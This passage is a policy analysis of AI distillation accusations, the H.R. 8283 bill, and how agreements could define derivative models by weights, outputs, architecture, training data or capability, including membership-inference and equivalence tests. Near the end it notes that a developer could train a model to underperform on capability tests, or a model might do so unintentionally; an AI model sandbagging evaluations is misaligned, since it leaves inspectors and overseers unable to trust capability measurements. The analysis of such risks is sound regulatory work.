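CNAS compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek had used for the stage of R1's training in which the model learns to imitate good answers. CNAS argues that even a third of the extracted text exceeds that figure "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be roughly 8 to 20 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The split was also unequal, and DeepSeek's share would be smaller than R1's dataset. That share has fewer exchanges than the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek took from its own R1 to train the R1-Distill models. Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, so the real totals may be higher.

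CNAS, Sokhansanj and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) all discuss the accusations without quoting a reply from any of the three companies. CNAS does cite two people in China, neither of whom spoke for the accused companies. A researcher at Fudan University wrote that Chinese AI companies should stop relying on "shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice was widespread.

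CNAS scanned the internet for software that resellers use and found it concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. It also reported that the top reseller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions. This supports Anthropic's description of the market, but the same resellers also serve ordinary users who can't buy access directly. Nobody outside the companies could check the main claim, that these accounts were used on behalf of these three developers. Just Security acknowledged that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies.

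### The White House memorandum and later steps

On 23 April, the day after the committee session, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. It asserted that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The administration promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable. The memorandum also recognised that distillation has legitimate uses, including in developing open-weight models.

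The memorandum doesn't restrict any model or penalise anyone. IAPS criticised it for not naming any legal powers the government would use and for ignoring the connection with chips, which a distiller needs to train on what it collects. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026). By mid-October, Zhou wrote, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

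A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, came out in October. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers rely on. A House committee had unanimously approved a definition six months earlier, but the new bill, from two other House members, would have NIST write another.

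### The dispute over a federal penalty

Hardly anyone in this debate defends using thousands of fake accounts. The main disagreements are about breach of contract, secret evidence and how much distillation helps the companies that do it.

CNAS and IAPS want the government to act. CNAS argues that no single company sees enough of an extraction campaign to stop it, and that antitrust and privacy law make companies reluctant to share what they know. IAPS's earlier memo, *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), argues that detection won't change behaviour without penalties, because the accused firms presumably knew they were breaking the terms and carried on.

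In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Maldonado also wants Congress to pass the bill, but with a narrower definition. Maldonado argues that federal sanctions should not depend on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often.

| Question | H.R. 8283 | CNAS's definition | Maldonado's proposal |
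|---|---|---|---|
| Is breaching the terms enough? | Yes, if they specifically ban training on outputs | Probably, because evading contractual controls counts | No, there must be intentional account fraud |
| Must the extraction be large? | No | Yes, "at scale" | Yes, it must be systematic |
| Must a foreign adversary be involved? | No, but only foreign parties face penalties | Yes | The stated target is strategic competitors |

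D's developer broke P's terms, but nothing in the example suggests that it used false accounts. The developer would be an attacker under the bill but not under Maldonado's proposal. Under CNAS's definition, that would depend on the scale and on the developer's links to a foreign adversary.

American law already draws a similar line. Sokhansanj explains that, since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime under the federal computer fraud statute, but using false accounts to get around a ban might be. The bill's first two conditions therefore mostly cover conduct that may already be illegal, while the third could bring a federal sanction for what is otherwise a breach of contract. Requiring the terms to specifically ban training on outputs meets part of Maldonado's objection, but a foreign doctoral student who trained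 a small model on a few thousand answers could still face sanctions. A minimum scale would exclude the student but still cover a large company that used its real name.

Maldonado's second objection concerns the attackers list. The evidence would come mostly from the companies that made the accusations, and a wrongly listed organisation might never see it. The bill makes this worse by barring the government from publishing an owner's confidential information without the owner's permission. Just Security replies that sanctions usually rest on undisclosed records, and that the required assessments and public list would at least make some of the evidence public, but a list of names doesn't show the evidence against them. Maldonado's remedy, a public summary of the evidence for each listing, would be a small burden. Anthropic had already published the number of exchanges and accounts it attributed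 to the companies without revealing customers' questions.

Sokhansanj asks how much distillation contributes to the abilities that governments worry about. DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than MiniMax did, yet its models are among China's strongest. CNAS might answer that Anthropic's count leaves out undetected campaigns and other companies' models, and OpenAI also named DeepSeek. CNAS further argues that if distillation weren't helping, these firms would be making "a remarkable strategic error". But if campaigns are cheap, a company might run one for a modest benefit, and IAPS describes the expected cost of a campaign as trivial compared with the value of what it extracts.

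CNAS concedes that it can't measure how much extracted data improves a model. The cleanest experiment would be to train the same model twice, with and without the extracted data, but that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain that pattern, but so could a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills. IAPS likewise accepts that imitating a stronger model doesn't always help, and argues for precaution.

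Sokhansanj wants the government to study the question before adopting stronger measures, and to help companies identify false accounts in the meantime. That order seems better, because the case for freezing a company's assets depends at least partly on how much distillation helps, while the case against false accounts doesn't.

The two sides are furthest apart on whether to call distillation theft. IAPS wants the bill to treat listed attackers as having engaged in activity connected to significant theft of trade secrets, which would allow further sanctions. Sokhansanj replies that a model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret when any customer can get them, and warns that the idea could spread to private lawsuits and give AI companies new rights over text their models wrote. IAPS acknowledges that its reading of trade secret law would be novel.

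### D stays in circulation

If D's developer is foreign and P's owner is American, H.R. 8283 covers the developer, and proving the case would be easier than proving from D's weights that P was its teacher. The bill also avoids catching innocent parties. F's developer may have collected some of P's answers from the web, but the bill clearly doesn't cover it because it never queried P. Nor does the bill cover a hospital that downloads D.

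But D itself remains unrestricted. Its developer can publish the weights before the government finishes its first assessment, and penalising the developer afterwards won't remove D from anyone's computer. IAPS noted that the bill wouldn't stop federal agencies from using such a model, and proposed an amendment barring them from using models made by entities of concern. Freezing the developer's assets could have some indirect effect. According to Just Security, American firms with products built on a sanctioned company's open-weight models would face hard legal questions.

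E is even harder to restrict this way, because its developer never queried P. Training on D's answers is not an attack either, even if E's developer knows where D came from, because D isn't an American closed-source model. CNAS describes this as part of the threat, because after one Chinese developer has extracted an ability, others can freely distil it from that developer's model.

The bill also has a gap when answers are sold. If a broker queried P and sold the answers to D's developer, the broker would be the attacker, but the developer might not be unless it had directed the work, because it queried nothing itself. The bill separately covers those who supply accounts, but not those who supply answers. A drafter could close the gap by covering anyone who knowingly trains on answers obtained through an attack. That would still be a rule about conduct, and it could also cover E's developer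 if it included answers passed on through another model. To restrict D or E when held by people who did nothing wrong, an agreement would have to count the distilled model itself as a derivative.

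## Counting models that share a design or training data

F's developer used P's architecture and G's developer used P's training data, but neither had P's weights or trained on its outputs. Rules about weights, outputs and extraction therefore don't cover either model. To cover them, a drafter would have to add "any model with the same architecture" or "any model trained on the same data". But sharing an architecture or training data with P is poor evidence that a model was derived from it, because unrelated developers routinely use the same designs and data.

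### What developers copy from one another

A drafter first has to decide what "architecture" includes. A developer can copy the number and width of another model's layers, or its type of attention. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer can also copy the routing, which sets how many expert blocks each layer has and how many the model uses for each token. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, is separate from the network. The training recipe, such as the schedule for how fast the weights change, isn't part of the finished model.

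DeepSeek published the design of its V3 model in December 2024, and other companies have openly built on it. Shaowei Liu, an engineer at Moonshot, wrote of the "tiny differences" between V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. NVIDIA's software handles K2 with the mapping it uses for other "DeepSeek-style architectures", according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K2*. Moonshot uses the name of DeepSeek-V3's model class to label the language part of K2.5, a later version.

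The South Korean company SK Telecom trained its A.X K2 model from scratch for a government project meant to reduce reliance on foreign systems. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits DeepSeek for two parts of the attention design and Moonshot's findings for the choice of 64 attention heads. The sizes of the DeepSeek and Moonshot models below come mostly from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

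| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 688 billion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 33 billion |
| Experts to choose from, and number used | 256, 8 | 384, 8 | 256, 8 |
| Width of the signal between layers | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention | Multi-head latent attention | The same | The same, with two additions |

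Multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about earlier words, which saves memory on long texts. A model can also share parts of its design with several others. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot's newer K3 is mainly a scaled-up version of the company's earlier Kimi Linear model but shares a routing component with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Some matches arise without copying. SK Telecom chose 256 experts partly because a power of two divides neatly among chips. Its tokeniser, which it carried over from its own previous model, has 163,840 entries, as does Kimi K2.5's. That number is 160 × 1,024, which is convenient for the same hardware reasons. An investigator who saw the matching sizes might suspect copying, but would have to compare the entries themselves to find out.

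### What a matching design shows

Anyone with a model's published weights can determine its architecture almost with certainty. Developers usually publish a configuration file that lists the layers, widths and experts. Without one, a tester can work out most of these from the shapes of the weight matrices. There is much less evidence of how the model was trained, so a tester generally has to rely on what the developer reports.

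An API that returns only text reveals very little about the layout. One exception is an API that returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A model normally calculates those scores as

z = Wh

where h is the final signal, a list of d numbers, and W is a fixed matrix with one row for each token. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same d columns. A tester who collects more than d lists will find only d independent ones, and so learns the model's width. For A.X K2, lists of 163,840 scores would vary in only 7,168 independent directions. Most commercial APIs return a few top scores or none, and the width alone doesn't show the number of layers or experts.

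Even a perfect match shows at most that a developer had access to a description of the design, such as a research paper, a configuration file or something a former colleague remembered. F's developer needed nothing else from P. Engineers have good reasons to copy a design that others have tested, but no such reasons to copy the arrangement of units in a model's weights. Liu says Moonshot ran many scaling experiments before it trained K2, and a competitor who ran similar experiments could well reach similar conclusions.

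### When the design is secret

F's developer might steal a design that P's developer keeps secret. Trade-secret law already covers much of this. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* explains that American law lets people work out a secret by taking apart a product they lawfully own, but not by espionage, stolen credentials or breach of a duty of secrecy. European law also permits reverse engineering, but lets a contract forbid it. In *E.I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970), an American court ruled against people who had photographed a chemical plant from the air while it was under construction, although the flight was legal.

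Under the law, liability depends on how someone obtained the secret. An engineer who moves to a competitor and describes P's routing may have broken a duty to the old employer. In July 2026 Apple similarly alleged that departing engineers took confidential hardware designs to OpenAI, which denies it. Liability can extend to a later user who knew, or had reason to know, that the information was improperly obtained or disclosed. A hospital that downloads F would rarely have reason to know this, so F would mostly stay in circulation.

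Export law could go further. American rules control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, but generally exempt anything already published. Sharing such information with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which matters when a secret is only a few sentences long. But the 2025 framework listed only weights, so a secret design would probably have needed its own entry before most transfers required a licence. H.R. 8283 mentions architectures, but its definition of an attack requires querying a model. If a government listed the design, it could add a foreign direct product rule to cover models built from it abroad.

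F could then be a derivative under a narrow wording that covers only models whose developer used an unpublished, listed design that it obtained improperly. To prove that from F's weights, P's developer would need a sealed, dated record of the design, and would need to point to features that somebody working independently would be unlikely to choose. An odd constant with no effect on performance is better evidence than a powerful new type of attention, because competitors have a reason to look for powerful types of attention themselves.

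### Testing whether a model saw a document

Proving that two models share training data is harder, because the data isn't in the model file. Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between records it was trained on and other records. They tested this on commercial services from Google and Amazon, and one of their datasets came from hospital discharge records.

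For a language model, a common version of the test works as follows:

1. The tester takes a passage of n tokens and finds the probability that the suspect model gives to each token, given the tokens before it.
2. The tester averages the logarithms of these probabilities. A higher average means that the model finds the passage easier to predict.
3. The tester subtracts the same average for a reference model that never saw the passage, the same correction that the training-order test makes.
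4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the tester concludes that the passage was in the training data. The threshold usually comes from passages that the tester believes were not.

In symbols, the score is

s(x) = L_f(x) − L_ref(x), where L(x) = (1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here f is the suspect, ref is the reference, and wᵢ is the i-th token of passage x.

Testing whether a model was trained on a particular text is a reasonable idea, but the results are mostly poor. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites an evaluation in which most such tests on large language models did barely better than chance, and a review that attributed much of the apparent success of the others to how researchers had built their test sets. Large training sets are part of the problem. The experiments in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) showed that, for a model of fixed size, the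 test becomes less reliable as the training data grows, until it fails on an average passage.

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of documents. The tester scores documents from the collection and comparable documents that the owner never released, then checks whether the first group scores higher on average. Each document provides only weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over many documents if the two groups really are comparable.

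### Why the false positive rate is hard to bound

Before accusing G's developer, a tester needs to know how often the test would flag a developer who had not used the data. That requires estimating how G would have scored if it had been trained without the data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this is impossible for a large commercial model, because outsiders don't know the rest of its training data and can't afford to retrain it without the disputed part.

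To estimate how often a test wrongly indicates that a model was trained on a document, testers usually check one model on many other documents instead of checking many models trained without that document. Suppose that, through luck in training, half of the models trained without document x still predict x well, but all of them predict other documents poorly. An accuser who has only one finished model and checks it on a thousand other documents will see no false positives, even though the true false positive rate for x is one half.

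Choosing comparison documents is also difficult. Articles from after the model's training cutoff mention later events, so the model may find them harder for that reason alone. Using only articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but the test then can't assess older documents. Unpublished drafts of the same article could serve as the comparison instead, but they may be less polished than the final version.

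Publishing a book also changes the rest of the web, because other pages then discuss it. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removes every extract from the books before training, the model will still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because its training data includes encyclopaedia entries and reviews about him. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found that membership inference tests often flag records that closely resemble the real training data. They pointed out that an accused company could use this in court to discredit the auditor.

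The 2024 critics accept evidence that avoids the comparison. If a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before releasing it, there are a billion numbers it could have added. The tester ranks them by how easily the model predicts each one. For any model trained without the article, at most k of the billion can rank in the top k, and the publisher's choice was random, so

false positive rate ≤ k / 1,000,000,000

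If the actual number ranks in the top 1,000, the false positive rate is at most one in a million, whatever the model. The proof requires that the number didn't spread to other pages. A watermark in the text provides a similar guarantee.

The critics also accept a long, unusual passage written out word for word as evidence that the model trained on it, because the model could have written so many other things. But a model may have trained on a passage it can't reproduce. In some experiments in *How much do language models memorize?*, the membership test scored 0.97 although the researchers could extract nothing.

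### An experiment with a near-identical model

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did what Zhang, Das and colleagues considered impossible for commercial models. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and their order. They sorted candidate documents into 7,814 pairs that were alike in source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token stage near the end of training with the chosen documents inserted. They compared the result with the institute's official model, which was trained in the same order without the insertions.

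The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. The researchers inserted one document from each pair into the training data, once. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs, so training left a trace. But at a 1 per cent false positive rate, the test identified only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. A version that adjusted for the noise in each document's score identified 8.8 per cent. If the simpler test were used to screen a pool in which 0.2 per cent of documents were real training data, it would be wrong about more than 99 of every 100 documents it flagged.

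Documents are much easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. For scientific papers from the arXiv repository, the share detected rose from 6 per cent with one copy to 41 per cent with four and 79 per cent with eight, although these figures rest on only about 100 pairs at each repeated level. Whether a model "trained on" a document is therefore partly a matter of degree. A rule that treats one stray copy like a hundred will be hardest to enforce for single copies, which matter least.

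Collections gave much better results. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a 5 per cent false positive rate. They needed 14 pairs when they used a separately trained reference model, and 87 when they used the publicly available version of the model from before this stage, which is closer to what an outsider would have. Most of the trace remained after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

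These results depend on matching the texts being tested with comparison texts of the same kind. Training on some arXiv papers made the model better at predicting unseen arXiv papers, and this improvement was larger than the extra gain from having trained on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials, and adding more papers would not have fixed this.

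Banaei and colleagues have therefore not refuted the 2024 argument. They tossed the coins before training and had a near-identical model for comparison, while an accuser who looks for comparison documents after a model comes out has neither the coin tosses nor such a model. The model they tested was also small, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a model like P. But the experiment shows that a data owner who plans ahead could answer much of the objection.

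### Common corpora and false matches

Shared data also makes other lineage tests less reliable. The clearest evidence is Wu and colleagues' comparison, in which shared data affected scores far more than shared design did. RWKV, one of the Pile models they compared, isn't a Transformer, the type of network that nearly all large language models use. After correction for shared vocabulary, it scored 0.43 against the Pythia models, the same as the average among the Pythia models themselves. Qwen and Pythia models are all Transformers but scored only 0.14 to 0.18 against each other before any correction.

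Overlapping training data can make it look as if one model was derived from another when it wasn't. OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, whose training collections overlap, scored 0.40 without the correction, slightly above the 0.39 average for fine-tuned models and their documented bases. A threshold low enough to catch the typical fine-tuned model would also catch this pair.

A regulator could therefore badly misjudge the test's error rate. In the earlier scan of 10,000 models, about 83 per cent of flags were right when the test wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of unrelated models. If 2,000 of the unrelated models instead shared P's main collection of web text, and the test wrongly flagged 10 per cent of those, it would flag on average 47.5 derivatives, 200 models that share the web text and 8 others. Only 19 per cent of its flags would then be right.

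Developers commonly train on some of the same data. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 8.2 trillion tokens before its final tuning stages. Around 3.9 trillion distinct tokens came from English web collections, the largest of which was NVIDIA's public Nemotron-CC. SK Telecom also used FineWeb2, a public multilingual collection. If P's developer had used Nemotron-CC too, a rule covering any model "trained on the same data" would make A.X K2 a derivative of P.

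A minimum overlap in training data would exclude some of these models, but the drafter would have to specify which model's data the overlap is a share of. Suppose G's developer had used all of P's data plus ten times as much other data. The overlap would be 100 per cent of P's data but only about 9 per cent of G's. Measuring either share requires both developers' records.

### A restricted dataset marked in advance

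A rule about data makes more sense when a government wants to control the data itself. Suppose a few institutes hold laboratory measurements of how changes to a virus affect its spread, and an agreement restricts these measurements because a model trained on them might learn something it couldn't learn from public data. Developers wouldn't collect the measurements by crawling the web, so an overlap in training data would be meaningful.

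The collection's custodian could build the coin tosses into every release:

1. The custodian sorts some of the records into pairs that are as alike as possible.
2. A coin toss for each pair decides which record goes into the released collection. The custodian keeps the other secret and deposits a sealed list of the tosses with a neutral body.
3. If a suspect model appears, the tester scores both records in every pair and checks whether the released ones score higher.

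A model whose developer never used the collection can favour the released records only by chance. The p-value is therefore exact whatever reference model the tester uses, provided that the released records haven't influenced other training data. A better reference model only makes the test more sensitive. The custodian doesn't have to invent records, which could mislead researchers. It can't watermark laboratory measurements the way it could watermark prose. Identifying numbers would help less here, because they wouldn't be in the training data of a model trained only on the genetic sequences.

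A standard approximation gives the number of pairs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detection:

n ≈ ((z + 0.84) / d)²

where d is the average difference within a pair divided by its spread. The value of z depends on the false positive rate, and is 1.64 for 5 per cent and 3.72 for 0.01 per cent. Banaei and colleagues measured d at 0.71 with their near-identical reference and 0.27 with the earlier public version. To reach a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the custodian would need about 40 pairs in the first case and about 290 in the second. A biological model might respond quite differently from a small language model, so somebody would have to repeat the experiment on one before writing such a number into an agreement.

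The test requires scores for particular records, which an API may not provide. It also can't show who passed the collection to the developer unless the custodian tosses a separate set of coins for each institute. The agreement would still need to define when a cleaned or translated copy counts as the restricted collection.

### Which of A to H the criteria reach

| Model | "Same architecture as P" | "Trained on any of P's data" |
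|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes, through P's weights |
| D | No | Probably, if its developer also used web text |
| E | Only if its developer chose P's design | Probably, if its developer also used web text |
| F | Yes | Probably, through public web pages |
| G | Only if its developer chose P's design | Yes |
| H | Only if its developer chose P's design | Probably, through public web pages |

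The broad wording about data could cover all eight models, including H, whose developer never used P. How many models the broad wording about architecture covers depends on how much detail it requires. If "same architecture" means only that both models are Transformers, it would cover all 32 models in the main comparison by Wu and colleagues, although 418 of the 496 possible pairs (84 per cent) have no documented relationship. If a tenth of the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face hold Transformer language models, the same wording would cover about 290,000 of them, nearly all unrelated to P.

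More specific wording covers fewer models, but it still covers some that were not derived from the controlled model. If DeepSeek-V3 were the controlled model, a rule covering its type of attention and its use of eight experts at a time would also cover Kimi K2, A.X K2 and every model fine-tuned from them. Wu and colleagues compared models trained on the Pile, including ten that their developers had trained separately. A rule restricting one of those ten and every model trained on the Pile would also cover the other nine, although none of them contains the restricted model's weights.

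F should therefore not count as a derivative just because it has P's design. If F's developer stole an unpublished design, P's developer has a trade-secret claim. A government that considers the design dangerous can list it as controlled technology. G should count only if its developer trained it on a restricted collection that was part of P's data. The restriction would then apply because of the collection, even if P had never existed.

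## Counting any model of equal capability

H's developer built it without P's weights, outputs, design or data, so none of the criteria so far gives a good reason to restrict it. But H scores the same as P, so a government that restricts P because of what P can do has the same reason to restrict H. An agreement can restrict H by covering every model at least as capable as the controlled one, however it was built.

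An agreement that covers any model of equal capability avoids the weaknesses of lineage tests, because nobody has to prove that one model descends from another. It does require measuring capability, which is hard enough that lawmakers have mostly used training compute as a stand-in. The 2025 US framework, the EU's AI Act and a draft treaty on superintelligence do this in different ways.

### The US clause on open models

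The US framework used capability to exempt models from control. In the preamble to its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised not to require a licence for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one for free.

The binding text works differently. It exempts a closed model whose developer trained it with fewer operations than a certain number, N. An exporter finds N in two steps:

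1. Identify the most advanced model whose weights anyone has published.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".

The benchmarks therefore apply only to the open model. The exporter compares N with its own model's training compute and never has to test that model. Suppose N is 3 × 10²⁶ operations. P took 10²⁶, so it is exempt, even if its developer's secret methods make it much stronger than any open model. A badly trained closed model that took 4 × 10²⁶ stays controlled, even if the best open model beats it at everything. The bureau believed that closed developers had private algorithmic advances that got more capability out of the same compute, so mistakes like the one with P were predictable.

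The bureau also specified that N should not fall when algorithms improve. Otherwise, an exporter could ship an exempt model in March and find in June that a more efficient published method had brought it under control. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, said this lets the scale "float upwards". It also suggested that exporters might find it very difficult to classify their own closed model against an open one, and noted that they could ask the bureau to classify the model for them.

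A technical note to the same entry made a model's history matter again. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations spent training it. The note on fine-tuned weights didn't cover D, but this one probably would have. If D's developer used 10²⁵ operations, mostly on P's answers, the total would be at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. In the note's own example, a teacher's compute also counts towards its student's student, so E would probably have been over the threshold too, though E's developer might not have known enough about D to calculate the total. Counting the teacher's compute is a sensible correction when compute stands in for capability, because a distilled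 model can be stronger than its own training compute suggests.

### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates some models based on their capability. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable tools and benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of what P took, has them. The developer of a model classified this way must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the classification doesn't ban the model or stop its export.

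The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models above it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of weights, the quality or size of the training data and the training compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions the number of users, how far the model can scale and its access to tools. Some of these criteria measure what went into the model and others its reach, so the Commission could designate a mediocre model with a huge number of users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says the decision should rest on an overall assessment. That gives a single regulator useful room for judgement, but inspectors from rival states could weigh the same criteria in good faith and disagree.

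The Commission must also update the compute threshold to reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the Commission also wants the threshold to single out the most advanced models, which use more compute every year, and that is a reason to raise it. A legislature has to decide whether it is worried about a fixed level of capability or about the most advanced models at any given time.

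### The training caps in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) addresses a fixed level of danger. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used to train P, and any run above 10²³ FLOP that starts from an existing model. Developers would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before any run above 10²² FLOP.

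The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning, so a model's origin makes almost no difference. It treats F, G and H alike, and it counts distilling a student like any other training. Unlike the US note, it does not add the teacher's training compute to the student's.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly. They chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they think a test after training would come too late. The treaty's technical body could still pause an approved run below the compute cap if monitoring found worrying abilities. Developers would also have to give inspectors supervised access to all their training data. This might let an inspector see that D's developer was training on P's answers, which is very hard to prove from D's weights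 afterwards.

The cap applies only to training, so P and its quantised copy A would stay in use. Scher and colleagues chose this because they thought it infeasible to stop people using existing models. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, many with public weights.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews other treaty proposals. Miotti and Wasil suggested the same 10²⁴ FLOP threshold, but would let a multinational consortium build models above it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a qualitative threshold of "tolerable" risk, which is closer to what people care about but gives inspectors no number to check.

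### Measuring whether two models are equally capable

Whether a model counts as equal to P depends largely on the tasks chosen. An "aggregate of widely used benchmarks" is an average, which hides differences between abilities. Suppose P scores 80 per cent on both coding and biology, while another model scores 95 per cent on coding and 65 per cent on biology. Both average 80 per cent, but a government worried about pathogens would treat them very differently. It would do better to name the abilities that led it to restrict P and test each one separately. The tasks also need to be hard enough to distinguish recent models, which would all look equal if they each scored 99 per cent.

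Test scores also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance out of it. A model may do much better with a good prompt, a search tool, more time to reason or a little further training. It may also do better with more attempts. If a model solves a task 30 per cent of the time, and the tester can recognise a right answer, ten tries will produce one about 97 per cent of the time. An agreement has to specify these conditions, or two honest testers will get different scores for the same model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related problem for compute caps, because some newer models gain ability from extra computing when people use them, and no count of training operations includes that.

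Refusals also distort the comparison, because a model that declines to answer dangerous questions scores badly on them. If B's developer removed P's safeguards, a naive test would rate B far above P, even if the two were equally capable. The tester should therefore compare versions that don't refuse.

A developer who wants to avoid a restriction also has a reason to want a low score. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and a developer could train a model to underperform on capability tests. A model might also do so without its developer intending it. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it lacks one. Inspectors who have the weights can fine-tune the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, which they usually can't do with only an API.

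This is the best argument for the odd construction of the US clause. The exporter compared training operations, so it would have gained nothing from its own model performing poorly.

### An equivalence test, with numbers

An ordinary statistical test checks whether two scores differ. If it finds no significant difference, the tester may just have used too few tasks. An equivalence test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the true scores differ by at least some margin m, and the tester needs enough evidence to reject it.

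Suppose P solves 400 of 500 tasks (80 per cent) and H solves 390 (78 per cent), and the agreement sets m at 5 percentage points. The tester calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for P's lead:

d ± 1.645 × SE

where d is the observed lead, here 2 points, and SE is its standard error. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points, the tester concludes that the models are equivalent. (A 90 per cent interval allows a 5 per cent chance of error on each side.)

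If the two models' successes are unrelated, so that knowing P solved a task says nothing about whether H did, the standard error is

SE = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. The interval runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points. Since 6.2 is more than 5, the tester can't conclude that the models are equivalent. An ordinary test for a difference gives a p-value of about 0.44, so the tester can't conclude that they differ either.

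When the test is inconclusive, H is restricted if its developer had to show a difference, but not if the government had to show equivalence. Whichever side benefits from an inconclusive result also benefits from a test with few tasks, so the agreement should fix the number of tasks as well as the margin.

Real models tend to succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, because some tasks are simply harder. That makes the comparison more precise. What matters is how many tasks only one of them solves. Let b be the number that only P solves and c the number that only H solves. With n tasks,

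SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

| Tasks only P solves | Tasks only H solves | Interval for P's lead, in points | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | −0.3 to 4.3 | Yes |
| 80 | 70 | −2.0 to 6.0 | No |

The scores in both rows are 80 and 78 per cent, so the models pass as equivalent if they disagree on 82 tasks or fewer. Fine-tuned models tend to repeat their parents' mistakes, which is what Stemma tests for, so B would probably disagree with P on fewer tasks than H would. Even a rule that ignores history would therefore catch P's relatives more easily than an unrelated model with the same score.

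The remedy for H is to test on more tasks. If the two models' successes are unrelated and P's true lead is 2 points, a tester needs about 2,300 tasks for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence.

The margin is a political choice. Neither row of the table would pass at 3 points, and both would at 7. A 5-point drop also increases the failure rate proportionally more when the starting score is higher. A drop from 80 to 75 per cent raises it by a quarter, while a drop from 98 to 93 per cent more than triples it.

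A rule should cover any model that scores no more than 5 points below P, rather than use the two-sided test. Under that test, C, with 50 per cent more training than P, might score 90 per cent and be exempt because its score was too high. The rule should also always compare models with P. If H became a reference model, a model 5 points below H would count next, and the threshold would gradually fall.

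### How a fixed bar ages

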